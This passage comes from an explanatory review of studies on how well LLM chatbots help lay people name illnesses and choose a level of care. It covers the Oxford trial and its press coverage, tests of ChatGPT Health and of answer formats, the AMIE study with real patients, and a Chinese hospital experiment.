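A smaller Google trial did ask users whether a more structured conversation helped them, though not with diagnosis. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, analysed conversations with 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used Gemini 2.5 Flash with minimal instructions, and the rest used a version that gathered background, explained what to expect and helped them draw up questions for the clinician. Among those who answered a survey straight afterwards, 73.8% of people who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the other.

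Feeling prepared is weak evidence of being better prepared. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the conversations also rated the structured ones as more comprehensive, but Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the users' own. Only 59 people reported back after seeing a clinician. Among them, 71.7% of the structured group and 69.2% of the other group had raised the topics they prepared, but the sample was too small to detect a modest difference.

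## How the trial was received and whether it holds for newer chatbots

Journalists covered the trial when it appeared as a preprint in 2025 and again when *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. The 2025 coverage tended to present people as the weak point, and The Decoder's headline referred to a "human bottleneck." VentureBeat, writing for companies that deploy chatbots, interviewed Volkheimer, who said that if customers aren't doing what a company wants, it should start by investigating why, and that blaming them is the last thing it should do. The trial reminded her of the early days of internet search, because chatbots also need well-written prompts.

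In 2026 the emphasis moved to the chatbots. 404 Media's headline, *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, closely matches a line on the Oxford group's project page. In the University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Payne warned that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous". Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, more cautiously announced that LLMs "may not improve public medical decision-making". The news service Scimex dropped the "may" when it carried that announcement under the headline *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

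Most reports said chatbots were "no better than" a web search. These included a Reuters story, reprinted in The Express Tribune as *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), and an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story in Daily Sabah, *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. This wording leaves out that chatbot users did worse at naming an illness, which Science News did report.

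The Oxford group's summary overstates the case against chatbots. Bean and colleagues write on the project page that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment", but the trial did not test unaided judgement. Payne's word "dangerous" fairly describes some conversations, such as the one in which GPT-4o told a person with signs of a brain haemorrhage to rest. However, the control group also underestimated urgency, so the trial gives no reason to think that a search engine is safer for deciding where to seek care.

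The New York Times reported, in an article reprinted by The Star, that mistakes appeared to result from user error about half the time. That figure probably comes from the 16 of 30 sampled conversations that began with an incomplete message, which is not a count of mistakes.

### What outside experts made of it

The outside experts reporters consulted mostly accepted the results. Scott Lucas, vice president for device safety at the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, told Science News that relying solely on a chatbot's output is not safe, though he thought models and users might eventually become sophisticated enough to close the communication gap. ECRI had already ranked medical use of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. Michelle Li, who studies medical AI at Harvard Medical School, said the trial confirmed concerns that machine learning researchers had long discussed. David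 Shaw, a bioethicist at Maastricht University, told AFP that it was "a very important study" and advised people to trust only reliable sources such as the NHS.

In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the surgeon Gezzer Ortega described the problem as a communication gap rather than a knowledge gap. That fits the results on naming illnesses better than those on choosing care, since the models often chose the wrong level of care even when given the whole scenario. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at Mass General Brigham, told the New York Times that this happens because models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports, with much less exposure to the free-form decision-making that doctors learn through experience. If she is right, better communication alone would not fix the choice of care.

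Criticism in the press was mild. In one article, Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out that people may talk differently about their own health than about a made-up case.

Researchers now cite the trial in arguments about systems it did not test. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) uses it to argue against autonomous triage, in which an AI decides how urgently a patient needs care with little or no clinician involvement. The trial's participants worked from written scenarios, though the paper describes them as conveying "their own problem". Controls could use any source they liked, but the paper describes them as having "no AI at all". The trial also left the final decision to the user, which an autonomous system would not do.

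In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of Patient Safety Learning, drew on the trial to ask whether Britain's NHS should help people use commercial chatbots more safely. He concedes that the NHS has no obvious mandate to do this. The trial makes the question reasonable but provides little evidence for an answer, because none of its participants received training.

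### The objection that the models are old

The participants used models from 2024, and the one from OpenAI had been phased out by March 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company's current models were significantly better at health questions. The company cited internal data showing fewer hallucinations and fewer errors in potentially urgent situations, and said its current models were roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Meta did not respond to the newspaper, and none of the three companies had responded to Reuters in February.

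Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that the models already had so much medical knowledge that improving it would be difficult. "The problem was interaction with people," he said. In the trial paper, Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. The gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it might grow.

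This reply is strong for naming illnesses, because the models alone averaged 94.9%, which leaves a better model about five points to gain. It looks weaker for choosing care, where they averaged 56.3% and had much more room to improve.

The trial contains some evidence that improving a chatbot's ability to choose the right level of care might not help its users. GPT-4o alone chose correctly 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 alone, yet its users did no better than Llama 3's. Given the margin of error, GPT-4o's users could have been at most about five points ahead, so they gained no more than about a third of the model's advantage. The two chatbots' explanations may have differed in clarity, which could have hidden a larger benefit.

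The reply is also weak because the interaction Mahdi blames depends on the chatbot as well as the person, and a model that asks better questions changes that interaction. If OpenAI's figure is right, its newer models already differ in a way that could matter. But "six times more likely" could still mean rarely, and the figure doesn't show that the models ask the right questions.

Bean and colleagues also call their results "a lower bound on performance", but they are not strictly a lower bound, because people using a newer chatbot could do worse. For example, its answers could be harder to use if they were longer and listed more possibilities.

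*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models open a conversation. In July 2026, the researchers sent three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic vague messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", then revealed more worrying facts in later turns. No lay people took part. The researchers ran four scripts with each model, 12 conversations in all, and scored what the chatbots wrote.

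In eight of these, the first reply included at least three questions that bore on urgency. In nine, it gave advice on home care before the patient had answered anything, sometimes in the same message as the questions, so someone who stopped reading halfway might never see them. One patient, who had diabetes and had skipped insulin, thought their vomiting was due to food poisoning. None of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medication.

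Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask first and advise later. This removed the early advice from all 12 conversations, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. So a chatbot can ask plenty of follow-up questions and still miss the important one. The researchers wrote the scripts to invite this kind of mistake and ran each one once per model and condition, so the counts don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

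### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the tool 60 written cases in 16 versions each, for 960 responses. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, in obstacles to getting care, and in whether friends or family played down the symptoms. No lay people took part. The researchers scored the chatbot's own choice among four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

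ChatGPT Health undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 responses came from four cases covering only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each illness appeared once with test results and once without. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), the chatbot did not undertriage in any of its 128 responses. Pooling the two sets of responses would lower the undertriage rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies are tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot identifies classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness will progress. In the asthma case, it identified an early sign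 of poor breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The explanation is plausible but is based on only two illnesses.

The chatbot also recommended too much care in some cases. It sent 65% of the cases that people could safely manage at home to a doctor, though never to an emergency department. In cases where two levels of care were acceptable, its recommendation shifted in 13% of responses when patients said friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. Most of those shifts stayed within the acceptable range. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared for only four of 14 cases about suicidal thoughts, and less reliably when the patient had a method in mind. The chatbot was therefore still inconsistent, as GPT-4o had been in the Oxford trial.

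### Whether the answer format caused the errors

Ramaswamy and colleagues required the chatbot to pick one of four letters and did not let it ask questions first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, David Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined how much these restrictions affected the results. Their study also had no lay participants and measured the chatbots' answers. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

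In their first study, five models judged 17 new scenarios. The models were right 63.6% of the time under the exam-style rules and 70.1% when they replied freely to messages written as a patient might write them. In one asthma case, three of the models chose the letter for emergency care in at most 24% of attempts, yet recommended emergency care every time when they replied freely. These results suggested that the exam format made chatbots look worse than they were.

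The second study, by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, complicated that conclusion. They ran the 60 original cases through six models, varying the case wording and the answer format separately.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Undertriage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
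| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

In the later study, free replies to patient-style messages did worst, and the researchers withdrew their general claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage. The first study had changed several things at once, including the instructions to the model, and had used different scenarios.

Much of the 50% comes from how the free-text replies were converted into scores. All the free-text errors on the emergency cases were one level too low. The replies typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. The two LLM judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. A doctor who reviewed a sample of replies considered 20 of 23 safe, and often disagreed with the official answer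 rather than with the chatbot.

The Oxford trial largely avoids this problem for its human participants, who chose a level of care themselves. The problem is more likely to affect the scores of the models tested alone, because those came from multiple-choice prompts. A different format might have raised or lowered GPT-4o's 21-point lead over its users by several points.

Conditional advice is also difficult for lay users because they have to judge whether the condition is met. A patient told to go to hospital if their breathing gets worse has to assess their own breathing. The Oxford participants were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones, so advice that a doctor considers safe may be less safe when a worried person has to apply it.

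A much smaller British test, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, gave ten written cases to ChatGPT and Gemini, with no lay participants. Both chatbots recognized all five emergencies, though they sometimes recommended more urgent care than a case needed. The result is encouraging, but with only five emergencies, the true success rate could still be only about half.

### Studies with real patients

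Google researchers and doctors in Boston tested a newer chatbot, AMIE, on real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 100 adults talked to AMIE, which was built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history, checked its summary with the patient and then suggested possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every conversation over a video call and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis, which was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%.

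These numbers suggest that a chatbot designed to interview people can get enough information from real patients, which the Oxford chatbots often failed to do. But the numbers may be somewhat too high, because the patients' own doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment, and it could have influenced the diagnoses the researchers scored it against. The study also had no comparison group.

The patients were also a selected group. They had to use a computer rather than a phone, and clinic staff had already determined that none of them needed emergency care. They had all booked an appointment, so they did not have to decide where to seek help. Brodeur and colleagues scored the diagnoses and treatment plans of AMIE and the doctors, but did not examine whether the patients could have acted correctly on AMIE's advice without a doctor.

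A much larger experiment did measure what happened after patients consulted a chatbot. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues randomly offered some outpatients at a large public hospital in China access to an LLM chatbot before their visit. The experiment lasted a month and covered more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%.

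If the offer affected only the people who took it up, it reduced prescriptions among them by about 27 points (4.6 divided by 0.17). The changes matched the chatbot's advice, which nearly always attached warnings to antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The changes were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input.

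Chatbot advice can therefore affect care even when most people ignore the offer. This is evidence against the idea that people fail to take in what a chatbot tells them, although "be careful with antibiotics" is easier to absorb than a list of possible diagnoses. Chen and colleagues cannot say whether the care improved, because some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others useful. In surveys, patients with access also reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow their doctor's advice, though some of these estimates were imprecise. The study involved real patients, but its main outcomes were what their doctors prescribed and ordered, and all the patients had already decided to go to hospital.

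Breda et al. and Tan et al. also randomized members of the public, but only between versions of a chatbot, and neither scored users' own medical decisions. No published randomized trial of a 2025 or 2026 model appears to have scored those decisions. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages and over time, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune. That study would best use new scenarios, because the original texts are now public and newer models may have trained on them.
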